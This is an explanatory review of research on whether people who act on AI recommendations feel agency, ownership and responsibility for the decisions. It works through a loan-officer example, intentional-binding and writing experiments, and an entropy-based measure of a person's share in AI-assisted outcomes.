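# Human-AI collaboration and the sense of ownership over AI-assisted decisions

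## What does it mean for a decision to be one's own?

In human-AI collaboration on decisions, a computer system supplies a score, classification or recommendation, and a person decides what to do about it. Banks use it in lending, hospitals in reading scans, and employers in screening applicants. Researchers often ask whether the decisions are right and whether people rely on the system too much or too little. They also study whether someone who follows an algorithm's advice feels in control of the choice, regards it as theirs, and expects to answer for it. In ordinary speech, the word "ownership" can refer to most of these. This research comes from several disciplines, including the psychology of action, organisational psychology and human-computer interaction.

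An example helps to distinguish the meanings. A bank's loan officer opens an application from a small business, which a scoring system has already recommended rejecting. She looks over the file, sees nothing that obviously contradicts the recommendation, and confirms it. The bank sends the applicant a refusal. Nobody forced her to agree with the system, and the bank's rules name her as the person who decides.

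The officer stands in at least six different relations to the refusal, so neither the fact that she made the decision nor the fact that the recommendation was there before she was is enough to settle whether the decision was hers.

| Term | Meaning | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | The experience of causing and controlling one's actions and their outcomes | Does she feel that she brought the refusal about? |
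| Psychological ownership | The feeling that something, here a decision, is "mine", whatever the legal position | Would she call it "my decision" and mean it? |
| Felt responsibility | How far the person who decided considers the outcome theirs to answer for | If the refusal was a mistake, does she think of it as her mistake? |
| Attributed responsibility | How far observers hold a person or a system responsible for an outcome | How would the applicant divide the blame between her and the system? |
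| Accountability | The obligation to explain and justify a decision to someone else | Must she give reasons to the applicant, her manager or an auditor? |
| Legal liability | Exposure to a legal penalty or a claim for damages | Could a court make her, or the bank, pay for an unlawful refusal? |

Agency, ownership and felt responsibility are states of the officer's mind, while attributed responsibility is a judgment other people make about her. Contracts, procedures and laws create accountability and liability, which can bind her whatever anyone feels. Her actual contribution is separate from all of these and depends on what difference her reading of the file made and whether the same refusal would have gone out without her.

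### One refusal, several relations

Suppose the officer is behind with her work and confirms forty recommendations in an afternoon without opening the files. One of the refusals turns out to be based on another person's credit record. She might sincerely say that this was the system's decision. The bank's procedures still require her to explain it, and if the refusal was unlawful, a court could make the bank, or in some circumstances the officer, pay. She can therefore be accountable, and even liable, for a decision that never felt like hers.

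In *Owning what one did not make*, a theoretical article on creative work with generative AI, Hong, Li and colleagues (October 2026) give a reason to expect this. They trace ownership, agency and answerability to different sources. Meaningful engagement with a piece of work supports the feeling that it is one's own, while control over how it takes shape supports the experience of being its agent. Observers judge who owes an explanation largely by asking who knew about the relevant decisions and who had the authority to approve or release the result. In their example, a manager who approves an email that a secretary drafted answers for sending it, and feeling no attachment to the wording does not reduce that duty. The loan officer who clicks "confirm" is in much the same position.

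Hong and colleagues also divide answerability into the obligation a person feels and the obligation others assign, and they expect the two to change separately. They predict that, if duties and authority stay the same, people who experience less influence over the content will feel less obliged to explain it, especially if the system seems to be a contributor with its own intentions. They also predict that replacing a human helper with an AI helper will reduce the credit observers give the person in charge for good results more than it reduces the blame for bad ones. The article reports no experiment testing these predictions, and it is about authorship, so applying it to loan decisions relies on analogy. The separation of concepts does not depend on the predictions being correct.

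The officer might also work in the opposite way. She reads the accounts, calls the applicant, drafts an argument for approval, finds it weak, and after an hour confirms the rejection the system recommended. She will probably regard this decision as her own, with some justification, since better accounts would have led her to override the system. Yet her work affected only how she reached the decision, so comparing the recommendation with the outcome would not reveal it.

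Her feelings are an uncertain guide to her influence. People often feel in control when they are not, as Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026) note in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, a philosophical article on how people perceive AI systems. Hong and colleagues add that a person can also be the main cause of an event without feeling in control of it.

A person can also have a sense of agency, or control, over an act without feeling that the decision was hers. Imagine that a new bank policy requires the officer to refuse all restaurants, and that she thinks the policy is foolish. She presses the button and knows that doing so produced the refusal, but she would not call the decision hers. She lacks something close to what psychologists call autonomy. *Vibe Interventions* (2026), a paper on AI tools for changing one's own behaviour, defines autonomy as the experience that one's actions are volitional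 and self-endorsed.

In all these variations the officer makes the final choice, but some banks do not leave that choice to the officer. A system has an advisory role when it makes a recommendation and a person makes the final choice, and a decisional role when its output settles the outcome, formally or in practice.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States about the AI systems they used at work, and found both arrangements. The physicians treated the system's output as a suggestion; "We make the final call," one radiologist told them. The five finance workers, bankers and a loan officer, used automated underwriting systems that generated the approvals and denials, which the workers then had to communicate and explain to customers. Lee and colleagues separate authority (who issues the decision) from accountability (who must justify it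 or absorb its consequences). They describe the bankers' situation as an asymmetry between the two, because authority had shifted to the system while the bankers remained accountable. This happens in ordinary jobs, though 16 interviews are too few to establish how common it is.

A system's formal role does not determine its role in practice, and engineers distinguish many levels of automation between pure advice and full control. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that an operator may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes the judgement itself by redistributing attention and confidence. On the afternoon when forty files went unopened, the officer's habits let the system make the decisions, although the bank's rules gave it only an advisory role.

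### Where the feeling of ownership comes from

Much of the recent work on AI and ownership borrows its theory from organisational psychology. In *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, a working paper from about 1998, Pierce, Dirks and Kostova defined psychological ownership as the state in which a person feels that a thing, or a piece of it, is "theirs". The thing can be non-physical, such as a job, team, project or decision. They argued that the feeling meets three needs: to have an effect on one's surroundings, to express who one is, and to have a place of one's own. Their later paper, *The State of Psychological Ownership*, extended the account and kept those three needs.

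Their account of how the feeling of ownership arises matters most for AI advice. They argue that a person comes to feel that something is hers by controlling it, coming to know it closely, and investing herself in it.

Pierce and colleagues expected that employees who take part in making a decision will tend to feel that it is theirs, and that centralised authority and formal rules, which limit their control, will weaken the feeling. An AI recommendation can also reduce control, even when the officer makes the final decision. Other people chose the criteria and the cutoff, and she sees the recommendation before she has formed a view. If overriding it takes a written justification and confirming it takes a click, she still has control, but using it takes more effort than agreeing. A respondent to a survey by Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*,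 described this reduced control: "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge."

Close knowledge creates a sense of ownership more slowly. Pierce and colleagues borrow the philosopher Simone Weil's example of a gardener who, after enough time among the plants, comes to feel that the garden belongs to him. An officer who has spent a morning with a firm's accounts knows its application in a similar way, but one who has seen only a score and a two-line summary does not. If the score comes from a model she cannot inspect, more time at the screen will not help her much. Another of Wei's respondents did not understand much of the computer code that an AI system had written, would not call it their own work, and did not "even feel responsible for it". This respondent felt neither ownership nor responsibility, though the definitions allow one without the other.

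Investment of the self covers time, effort, ideas, skill and judgement. Pierce and colleagues consider creating a thing the most obvious way to invest oneself in it, and probably the most powerful. Complex jobs that call for discretion also allow this investment, while standardised jobs do not. Advice can reduce it just by arriving quickly. The officer no longer has to weigh the applicant's debts against the order book, or draw on her own experience of seasonal businesses, because she already has a candidate answer.

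*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that suggests how large such an effect can be. All 470 participants completed the same guided reflection on their past year. One group then wrote three personal goals, while a large language model wrote the other group's goals from their reflections. The model's goals scored higher on a standard checklist for well-formed goals (specific, measurable, achievable and so on), but people felt much less ownership of them. The gap between the groups was 1.38 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological experiment. Since only the writer of the final text differed, authorship is a good candidate for the cause. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the three routes, because people who receive finished goals lose some control, some knowledge and some investment all at once. The size of the effect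 also may not carry over to decisions such as refusing a loan. A personal goal expresses who someone wants to become, and the same person must then carry it out, whereas a loan refusal concerns somebody else and is finished once the letter is sent.

The theory also allows for AI help that does not weaken ownership. Wei and colleagues asked people to describe one recent AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that did not. Only 42% were sure they could have done the first task without AI, compared with 63% for the second. The makers of some of the most strongly owned projects, such as a children's book by a writer who could not draw, could not have completed them alone but had kept control of the work's direction.

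The survey is small, and the researchers call its sample biased. It was completed by 52 people, most of them heavy AI users whom the researchers had reached through their own networks and social media. Respondents also chose the tasks, and the ones they disowned were often chores such as routine emails, which one person would "rather not have had to do in the first place". Handing these tasks to AI may have weakened ownership, or people may have handed over tasks they never cared to own. Likewise, in the loan case, the officer's fortieth routine application of the day might not have felt like her decision in 1990 either, with a paper form and no algorithm. To show that the advice weakens ownership, a study needs to compare advised work with the same work done unaided.

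Pierce and colleagues also expected responsibility for a thing, whether real or perceived, to produce a sense of ownership of it, because people put care and energy into what they must answer for. If they are right, a bank that makes its officer answerable for refusals may change how she works on them, and therefore how far they feel like hers. Requiring her signature without changing how she works would make her responsible for the refusals but would not make them feel like her own.

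### What the measures record

Researchers can ask the officer about her decision in a questionnaire. They can also measure her behaviour, such as how often she departs from the recommendation or how long she keeps a file open. Or they can use vignettes, short invented stories that participants read and rate, to find out how other people judge her. A result from one method does not establish what the others would show. An officer may rate her decisions as fully her own yet never depart from the system's recommendations, and readers of a vignette may blame her for a refusal that does not trouble her.

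The gap between what people report and what they do appears even within single studies. Two weeks after the goal-setting experiment, Chi and colleagues found that 72.8% of the people who had written their own goals had acted on two or more of them, against 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. Ownership ratings statistically accounted for all of the difference in motivation but only part of the difference in action. People also sometimes claim authorship of AI-generated text that does not feel like theirs, and *Vibe Interventions* cites this finding as a reason to measure authorship and ownership separately.

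Observers' ratings of responsibility can also differ from how they treat the decision-maker. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants judged people who had followed advice. Participants shifted slightly more responsibility onto a human adviser than onto an AI adviser (37.79 against 35.74 for selfish advice, on a scale where higher numbers put more responsibility on the adviser). When they could punish the decision-maker, the type of adviser made no difference, although the ratings gave reason to expect less punishment for following a human.

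Sense of agency is harder to measure than the rest, partly because it has more than one component. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* distinguishes the judgement of agency, which is a considered assessment made after the event, from the feeling of agency, which is an immediate sense of control during the act. Questionnaires measure the judgement, while researchers often measure the feeling through intentional binding, the shortening of the perceived interval between a voluntary action and its effect. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, points out that explicit and implicit measures frequently fail to correlate, and that causes other than agency can shorten the perceived interval.

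Kong's second complaint is that experiments typically measure control over a movement or its effect, as when a participant presses a button to produce a tone. They do not measure the experience of having originated the choice, which Kong calls decision-level agency and finds "almost absent" from current research. The loan officer may feel in full control of the button and the letter it sends, and still doubt that she was the one who chose to refuse. Kong's framework is theoretical and comes with no experiment of its own, but Kong cites one encouraging result, in which participants who believed that a particular thought had triggered a sound reported about as much agency as when they believed that a movement had done so.

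## Does working with an automated system weaken felt control, ownership and responsibility?

A volunteer who has just watched a computer do half of her task can guess how much control the experimenter expects her to report, and she may answer accordingly. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics, and *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* mentions them as a possible source of distortion in explicit reports of agency. Researchers who use intentional binding avoid some of this problem because they ask the volunteer only about time.

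### Timing a key press

*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review article, describes the original method, which uses a clock face with one hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds. The volunteer reports where the hand was when something happened. In one block of trials, she presses a key whenever she likes, nothing follows, and she reports when she pressed it. In another, she hears a tone she did not cause and reports when it came. These two blocks measure how early or late she places each event when it occurs alone. In the remaining blocks, her key press causes the tone after a fixed delay, and she reports the time of the press or of the tone.

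Suppose the delay is 250 milliseconds. (The figures here and in the table below are invented but realistic in size.) When each event occurs alone, she places the press 10 milliseconds too early and the tone 15 too late. When the press causes the tone, she places the press 10 milliseconds too late and the tone 30 too early. Her estimate of the press has moved 20 milliseconds towards the tone, and her estimate of the tone has moved 45 towards the press. The gap she perceives has therefore shrunk from 275 milliseconds to 210, and this shrinkage is called the binding effect.

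Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) point out in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* that the clock takes a long time to administer and is poorly suited to visually demanding tasks. A simpler method is to have people directly estimate the gap between an event and a tone. Here the tone comes 600 milliseconds after the event, and each volunteer estimates the gap four times in each condition.

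| Condition | Estimates (ms) | Mean (ms) | Shortening compared with watching (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She watches the computer press the key | 610, 580, 640, 610 | 610 | – |
| She chooses a key and presses it | 480, 530, 500, 450 | 490 | 120 |
| The computer chooses a key and she presses it | 540, 570, 560, 530 | 550 | 60 |

A researcher would conclude that she had a sense of agency in both conditions where she pressed the key, but a weaker one when the computer chose for her. Only the differences between conditions matter, so the last column would stay the same if she overestimated every interval by 100 milliseconds.

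After the same trials, the researcher could also ask the volunteer to rate, from 1 to 100, how much control she felt over the tone. Knowing who had chosen the key could influence her rating, as could her opinion of computers. But ratings have a large advantage for studying decisions, because a researcher can ask about anything, including whether the choice felt like the volunteer's own. An interval estimate concerns only an action and what closely follows it.

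### Autopilots, partners and drones

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) moved the study of binding from key-and-tone experiments to a simulated cockpit. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, supervised a plane on a set flight path. When another aircraft appeared in the way, the plane needed a new heading. After the system detected the conflict, changing the heading took three steps, which the researchers handed to the autopilot one at a time.

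| Level of automation | Who chooses the heading | Who dials it in | Who presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | System | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and implementation | System | System | Person |
| Full automatic control | System | System | System |

Then, 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the button press, participants received a message about whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. They estimated the delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. After nine trials at each level, they also rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

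With each added step of automation, estimated delays grew longer, which means less binding, and the ratings fell. The two measures also correlated within individuals, at −0.84 on average, which Berberian and colleagues took as support for binding as a measure of agency. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because each person contributed only four points and the same manipulation moved both measures. At the shortest delay, the level of automation made no detectable difference to the estimates. Under full automation, participants had no button press to time, so they timed the gap from a green light and a sound instead.

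The three levels at which the person pressed the button allow a cleaner comparison. The press was the same each time and the manoeuvre depended on it, yet participants perceived a longer delay when the system had chosen the heading. Deciding what to do seems to contribute to people's sense of control when they later do it. A loan officer who confirms a recommendation with a click may therefore feel less control than if she had made the decision herself. However, she can reject the recommendation, whereas participants in the experiment dialled in the heading the system displayed, with no mention of an option to reject it.

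The low ratings also accurately reflected how much people had contributed. Someone who watches an autopilot change course did not cause the change, and someone who only pressed the last button caused less of it than someone who did everything. Researchers need to hold the person's contribution constant to find out whether a machine makes people feel less in control than they are.

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, came close to doing so. In their online game, a circle grew on the screen and players pressed the space bar to stop it. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red. They played some blocks alone and others with "Bobby", a smiling emoji that the instructions described as an artificial partner who could also stop the circle. Bobby was a script that acted on 30% of trials, and only when the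 circle was already large. In a baseline block, players just watched the circle stop. A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and after each trial players held down the space bar to reproduce the time between the tone and the circle's change of colour. They then rated their control from 1 to 100.

The analysis included only trials on which the player stopped the circle, so the player's action was the same with or without Bobby. A second experiment added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act. In the table, a lower ratio of reproduced to actual time means stronger binding.

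| Condition | Control rating, experiment 1 (123 players) | Time ratio, experiment 1 | Control rating, experiment 2 (102 players) | Time ratio, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 32 | 1.10 | – | – |
| Playing alone | 69 | 0.98 | 72 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watching | – | – | 70 | 0.87 |
| Bobby able to act | 63 | 0.91 | 62 | 0.84 |

Players with a partner able to act reported less control and showed more binding. For a gap of 800 milliseconds, the change from 0.98 to 0.91 is a drop from about 784 to about 728 milliseconds.

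The fall in reported control is much better supported than the rise in binding. Le and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. By convention, values above 3 support an effect. The factor for the control ratings was 7.5 in the first experiment and more than 1,000 with both experiments combined, while the factor for binding was 2.3 and then 3. Le and colleagues also conclude that binding increased because Bobby could act, not merely because Bobby was there. A direct comparison of those two conditions clearly supports this explanation for the control ratings but shows no significant difference in binding.

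If the rise in binding is real, the researchers' explanation is that playing with Bobby made pressing more of a choice. A player alone had to press or lose the most points, while a player with Bobby could also wait for Bobby to stop the circle. Earlier experiments had linked a wider choice of actions to stronger binding. Having to think about what Bobby might do could also have made the decision harder, and so lowered the control that players reported. On this account, the cockpit and game results need not conflict, since the autopilot took choices away from people and Bobby gave them an extra one. AI advice leaves every option open and suggests which to take, so it is hard to predict its effect from either experiment.

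In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), a study from the Royal Military Academy in Belgium, military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They did this without AI support, with an aggressive AI system, and with a conservative one. The system's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials. The cadets reported less responsibility with either system than without AI support, so the drop does not seem to depend on whether the system was aggressive or conservative.

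The implicit measure of agency was also higher in this study, but the increase was in morally difficult trials compared with easy ones. The researchers do not attribute it to the AI support, so the result does not clearly repeat the pattern in the circle game. The findings may also not apply to civilians such as radiologists or bankers. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* compared junior cadets with civilians and found that the cadets gave long interval estimates even when they chose freely, which suggests a generally weaker sense of agency.

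It is also unclear whether the cadets were mistaken. If the system's input did change their decisions, a cadet who reports less responsibility may be fairly describing how the decision was made, even though he still ordered the attack.

In two online experiments, Didion and colleagues reversed the arrangement, so that the person gave an instruction and the computer acted on it. They adapted the experiment in *Action and perception in social contexts*, in which one person (the leader) pressed a key to signal another (the follower) to press a key. In that experiment, the leader showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person showed it for the final outcome.

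In the second and better of the two computer versions, with 47 people in the analysis, the player pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost moved in that direction and gained or lost ten points. In one condition the player chose the direction with an arrow key, and in the other the player pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Players underestimated the time between their key press and the voice, but not the time between the voice and the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to either estimate, but it made a large difference to whether players said afterwards that they had caused the movement. They mostly thought they had when they picked the direction, and mostly thought they had not when the computer picked it.

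Didion and colleagues conclude that people have no immediate feeling of agency over the final outcome of an instruction, though they may judge that they caused it. The claim about immediate feeling is a little too strong. Before testing for binding, the researchers used a regression to remove the effect of interval length, which leaves errors that average zero across the trials included. If they fitted one regression to both gaps, as they appear to have done, a negative average for the first (−42 milliseconds) would make a positive average for the second (+31) almost inevitable. The results therefore support a difference between the gaps without establishing that there was no binding for the movement. The experiment also offered little real choice, since players who could pick the direction went for the points 99% of the time.

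### What the split between the measures means

Most of these researchers explain the disagreement between ratings and binding by distinguishing judging that one was in control from feeling it. Le and colleagues propose that ratings reflect how people consciously attribute responsibility, while binding reflects how strongly the mind represents the causal link between an action and its effect. On this view, the loan officer could have a strong automatic sense that her click produced the refusal yet report little control over it, without either measure being wrong.

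Critics think binding has little to do with agency. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* summarises their objection, which goes back largely to the psychologist Marc Buehner. Binding appears wherever people link a cause with its effect, even when the experiment controls for agency and intention. People seem to perceive causes and effects as closer together in time than unrelated events, and an intentional action is one sort of cause among many. Predictability and attention may also play a part. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* adds that recent experiments have found about as much binding without intended actions as with them, and that where intention did have an effect, it was rather small.

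Defenders point to involuntary movements. A magnetic pulse to the brain can make a volunteer's finger twitch and press the key. The twitch causes the tone just as reliably as a voluntary press, but the two do not seem closer together in time, according to *Beyond the “urge to move”*. If causation were sufficient, they should. The critics reply that this research had methodological shortcomings. They also note that in some of the pulse experiments the action and the tone seemed further apart, which they consider easy to explain by causal inference but hard to explain by intention. Later experiments have not settled the matter. Le and colleagues cite one that found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements, and another that found the contrary.

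Le and colleagues adopt a more modest defence. They accept that causality contributes to binding, and they compare the condition in which people act with a control condition that has the same events and delays but no action. Any additional binding when people act can then count as evidence of agency. This rule is sensible but does not fully answer the objection, because the circle in their control condition stopped by itself, which removed the player's causal role as well as her intention.

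The objection is weaker against the cockpit experiment than against the ghost game. In the cockpit, the button press had the same causal role at three of the four levels, so a simple causal account does not explain why the perceived delays grew. Mental workload is another possible explanation, because choosing and dialling in a heading kept participants busier, which can distort their perception of time. But earlier work cited by Le and colleagues found that a heavier load weakens binding, while the busier participants in the cockpit showed more of it. The main weakness of the cockpit result is its small sample of thirteen participants. In the ghost game, players may have treated their key press as the cause of the voice and the voice as the cause of the movement, which would produce the same estimates without telling us much about felt control.

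For AI-assisted decisions, the ratings should probably carry more weight than the intervals. Binding concerns a delay of a second or two after a button press, but a loan applicant may receive the refusal days after the officer's click. The part of the process that matters most for ownership also comes before the click. In the ghost game, only the ratings distinguished players who had chosen from those who had not. However, ratings depend on what people know or believe about the set-up. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people working with a computer judged that they had caused an outcome when the experimenter told them so, but did not show the implicit sense of agency that appeared with human partners. Still, in the cockpit, the circle game and the drone task, people reported less control or less responsibility when a machine shared the work. In the circle game,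 they did so even on trials where they had acted alone.

### Owning what a machine helped to write

None of these experiments measured whether people felt that a decision was their own. Most experiments on that feeling use writing tasks, where researchers can easily vary how much of the work a language model does. The title of *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) states the basic finding. The study used time delays to get people to write longer prompts.

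*Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 138 people did a writing task either on their own or with a GPT-based assistant. Those with the assistant reported less control, less investment of themselves, less knowledge of the text and less of a match between the text and themselves. The first three are the routes to psychological ownership that Pierce and colleagues proposed. Ownership and perceived responsibility were also lower, and ownership "fully" mediated the fall in responsibility.

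Mediation is a statistical claim that one variable affects another through a third. For example, using the assistant might lower ownership by one point on a seven-point scale, and among people who worked in the same way, each additional point of ownership might be associated with half a point more responsibility. The expected effect through ownership would then be a half-point fall in responsibility. If the observed fall is also about half a point, there is no detectable direct effect of the assistant, and researchers call the mediation full.

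This result fits the idea that people feel less responsible for what does not feel like theirs, but it does not establish that the loss of ownership caused the loss of responsibility. Rose and colleagues controlled who used the assistant, but not how much ownership people felt. Working with the assistant might reduce effort, and the reduced effort might lower both ratings. The influence could also run the other way, if people come to feel that a text is theirs because they expect to answer for it. And with 138 participants, the study could have missed a direct effect large enough to matter. A stronger test would vary felt ownership while keeping the amount of AI help the same, and measure whether responsibility also changed.

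People may also put their names to work that they do not regard as theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Participants wrote one card themselves, could change up to 30 words of a draft by the language model GPT-3 for another, chose the third from three finished texts, and had no say in the content of the fourth. They then uploaded the cards to a blog-style website with an open field for the author. To measure ownership, the researchers asked "To whom should this text belong", and participants answered on a slider from "me" to "AI".

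Participants reported more ownership of a text when they had more influence over it. They did not feel that they owned or had authored the AI-generated cards, but they tended not to name the AI as an author when they published them. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, and found it again in a second experiment with 96 people. Training the model on a participant's own writing did not change the effect. In the second experiment, some participants believed that a human ghostwriter had helped them, and participants were more willing to credit ownership to a human than to an AI.

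One weakness is that the ownership question asks whom a text *should* belong to, which is partly a question about fairness. People might credit the AI with a card they feel attached to, or claim one they don't. The gap between private and public answers still matters for decisions. An auditor can learn from the signature on a loan refusal or a medical report who is accountable, but if people sign decisions as they sign postcards, the auditor can learn very little from it about whether the signer feels the decision was theirs.

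The form of AI help matters more than the amount. In *Between the Spark and the System*, 400 people did a creative task with an AI system that either supported their work or automated it, and those with the supporting system felt more ownership. The survey by Wei and colleagues also supports this, since people felt strong ownership of projects they could not have completed alone. Respondents tended to keep their sense of ownership when they led, revised or rewrote, and to lose it when they merely approved what the system produced. Some even felt more ownership after bad output. One said this was "because AI failed so horribly", as seeing what was wrong had shown this person what to write. This effect is worth testing with AI advice, because people who examine and reject a recommendation might feel more strongly that they made the decision than if they had received none.

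Regular chatbot users can also describe AI as increasing their agency. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Google and the research firm Gemic, reports on 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, followed through diaries, interviews and visits in 2025. Their most common experience was a greater ability to shape their own lives. A parent in Singapore had used a chatbot to learn about support services for an autistic son, could now judge whether clinicians were worth their fees, and said, "I no longer feel that I'm out of control." Errors seldom put these users off. One business owner kept using her chatbot after it had failed to produce a promised presentation ten hours before a meeting with investors.

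This is consistent with the experiments, because Beacock and colleagues define agency as the ability to take meaningful action in the world, which they say does not reduce to a feeling of control over particular actions and consequences. The parent might be better able to choose a clinician and still feel that the chatbot had made the choice. The researchers also recruited people who already used AI every day, which leaves out anyone who had tried it, felt diminished and stopped. Even these participants had worries, and one feared that he was "getting dumb". The researchers warn that a feeling of agency may not turn into lasting ability.

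### From writing to deciding

The importance of influence over the process seems the safest finding to apply to decisions. The cockpit participants felt less control when the system chose the heading, the postcard writers felt less ownership when the system chose the words, and the survey respondents disowned work they had only approved. These feelings differ and were measured in different ways, but they weaken under similar conditions. Lack of understanding probably matters for decisions too, when an officer cannot explain a score, as it does when a person cannot follow AI-written code.

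The analogy between writing and deciding does not hold when a person selects from finished options. In the postcard experiment, a participant who picked one of three finished cards had not written anything, so it is no surprise if the card did not feel like her own. But deciding ordinarily consists of picking one of several options. Judges choose between arguments that lawyers have prepared, and managers choose between plans drafted by their staff, yet people don't generally believe that these decisions are not theirs. The large losses of ownership in writing may therefore overstate the loss when an AI system presents options and a person chooses among them. They may be a better guide when the system presents a single answer for the person to confirm.

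Texts also have a personal voice, which most professional decisions lack. Many of Wei and colleagues' respondents disowned emails that did not sound like them, but a decision such as "refuse" reads the same whoever chose it. AI help therefore cannot weaken ownership of such a decision by making it sound like someone else's. The officer may also miss a warning, however, since nothing in the decision itself would remind her that she had contributed little to it.

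The link from ownership to responsibility is the least certain to carry over from writing to decisions. Participants who write postcards in an experiment have no assigned duty to their readers, and a dull postcard does no harm. A loan officer has to answer for refusals as part of her job, so she might feel responsible for one that never felt like hers. The cadets' answers suggest that having such a role doesn't fully protect a person's sense of responsibility, because those with the authority to order or withhold an attack reported less responsibility when an AI system supported them. It would take a further experiment to establish whether they also felt less ownership of the attack, and whether that was why they felt less responsible.

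## How much does the person contribute when an algorithm advises?

To judge whether the cadets with AI support were right to report less responsibility, researchers need an estimate of their contribution that doesn't depend on asking them. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose one in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They call it "causal responsibility" and distinguish it from role duties, legal liability and moral responsibility. "Share" is a safer term, because the estimate is of a share of the contribution.

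We can measure the loan officer's contribution by how well a colleague, after long practice, could guess her decisions from the system's recommendations alone. If he always guessed right, her decisions would add nothing he could not have worked out from the recommendations. The harder her decisions are to guess, the larger her share.

Entropy, written H, turns this difficulty into a number. It measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is before anyone knows it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a foregone conclusion has 0, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. For two possible outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the formula is H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The person's share is then

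share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the outcome, Y is the system's recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the recommendation is known.

Suppose the bank approves half of all applications, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The officer departs from the recommendation in 10% of cases, whichever way the system advises. The colleague who knows the recommendation can guess her decision correctly nine times in ten, but he can't tell which files will be the exceptions. His remaining uncertainty, H(Z|Y), is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits per file. Dividing by H(Z) gives her a share of 0.47. If she departs in only 1% of cases, her share is about 0.08. The share is the fraction of uncertainty about her decisions that remains once the recommendation is known, not the percentage of decisions in which she departs from it.

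Douer and Meyer write conditional entropy with a slash instead of a vertical bar. In their general formula, the numerator is the entropy that remains once everything the automation did is known, including the data it collected and its analysis as well as its recommendation. The short version above is their simplification for a system that only passes a classification to a person with the final say. The two versions can give different results. Suppose the officer's screen also shows how confident the system is, and she reverses exactly the 10% of recommendations with the lowest confidence. A colleague who knew the confidence scores could predict every decision, so her share under the general formula would fall from 0.47 to 0, even though distrusting low-confidence recommendations was her own policy.

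### Coin tosses and careful readers

The formula uses only the pattern of recommendations and outcomes, so very different officers can have the same share. The cases in the table are invented. In them, the system recommends approval half the time, and each officer treats both kinds of recommendation alike.

| What the officer does | Decisions that differ from the recommendation | Share |
|---|---|---|
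| Confirms everything without opening a file | 0% | 0 |
| Reads every file closely and agrees each time | 0% | 0 |
| Departs when the file gives her good reason | 10% | 0.47 |
| Rolls a ten-sided die and departs whenever it shows a 1 | 10% | 0.47 |
| Tosses a coin for every file | 50% | 1 |
| Reverses every recommendation | 100% | 0 |

The officer with the die has the same share as the one with good reasons because the model assumes no random noise inside the combined system. Any variation that the automation does not explain therefore counts as the person's contribution, whether it comes from insight, boredom or a misclick. The officer who reverses every recommendation has no share because her decisions are perfectly predictable from the recommendations.

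The careful reader's share of zero is easier to defend. If she reads a thousand files and agrees with every recommendation, her reading changed none of the outcomes. But unlike the officer who opened no files, she would have stopped a bad recommendation if one had come up. Even an officer who catches one disastrous error in ten thousand files has a share of only about 0.0015, because entropy depends on how often outcomes occur, not on how much they matter. The share measures average influence, so it is a poor guide to diligence or blame.

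The formula can also underestimate the person's contribution. Consider an officer who never looks at the recommendation and agrees with it 90% of the time only because she and the system are both good at spotting bad loans. Her share is also 0.47, even though the system had no effect on her. The formula measures how closely decisions and recommendations go together, and they can go together because both follow the same facts. An auditor with only the bank's records could not tell this officer from one who relies on the system. He would need some decisions that she made before seeing the recommendation.

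### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer also use the formula to predict what share a person ought to have, given her ability and the system's. They apply signal detection theory, which describes how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart when the evidence overlaps. Loan applicants who will default tend to have worse files than those who will repay, but some defaulters have good files. The loan officer's sensitivity is the difference between her average impressions of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, she would classify about 69% of applicants correctly at a sensitivity of 1 and about 87% at 2.3.

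An ideal officer knows how good the system is and adjusts to it. She needs less evidence from the file to refuse when the system recommends refusal, and more when it recommends approval. She adjusts more to a better system, so her share is smaller. In the settings Douer and Meyer calculated, her share drops below 20% once the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and approaches zero at three times. If the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor system adds little even to poor judgement.

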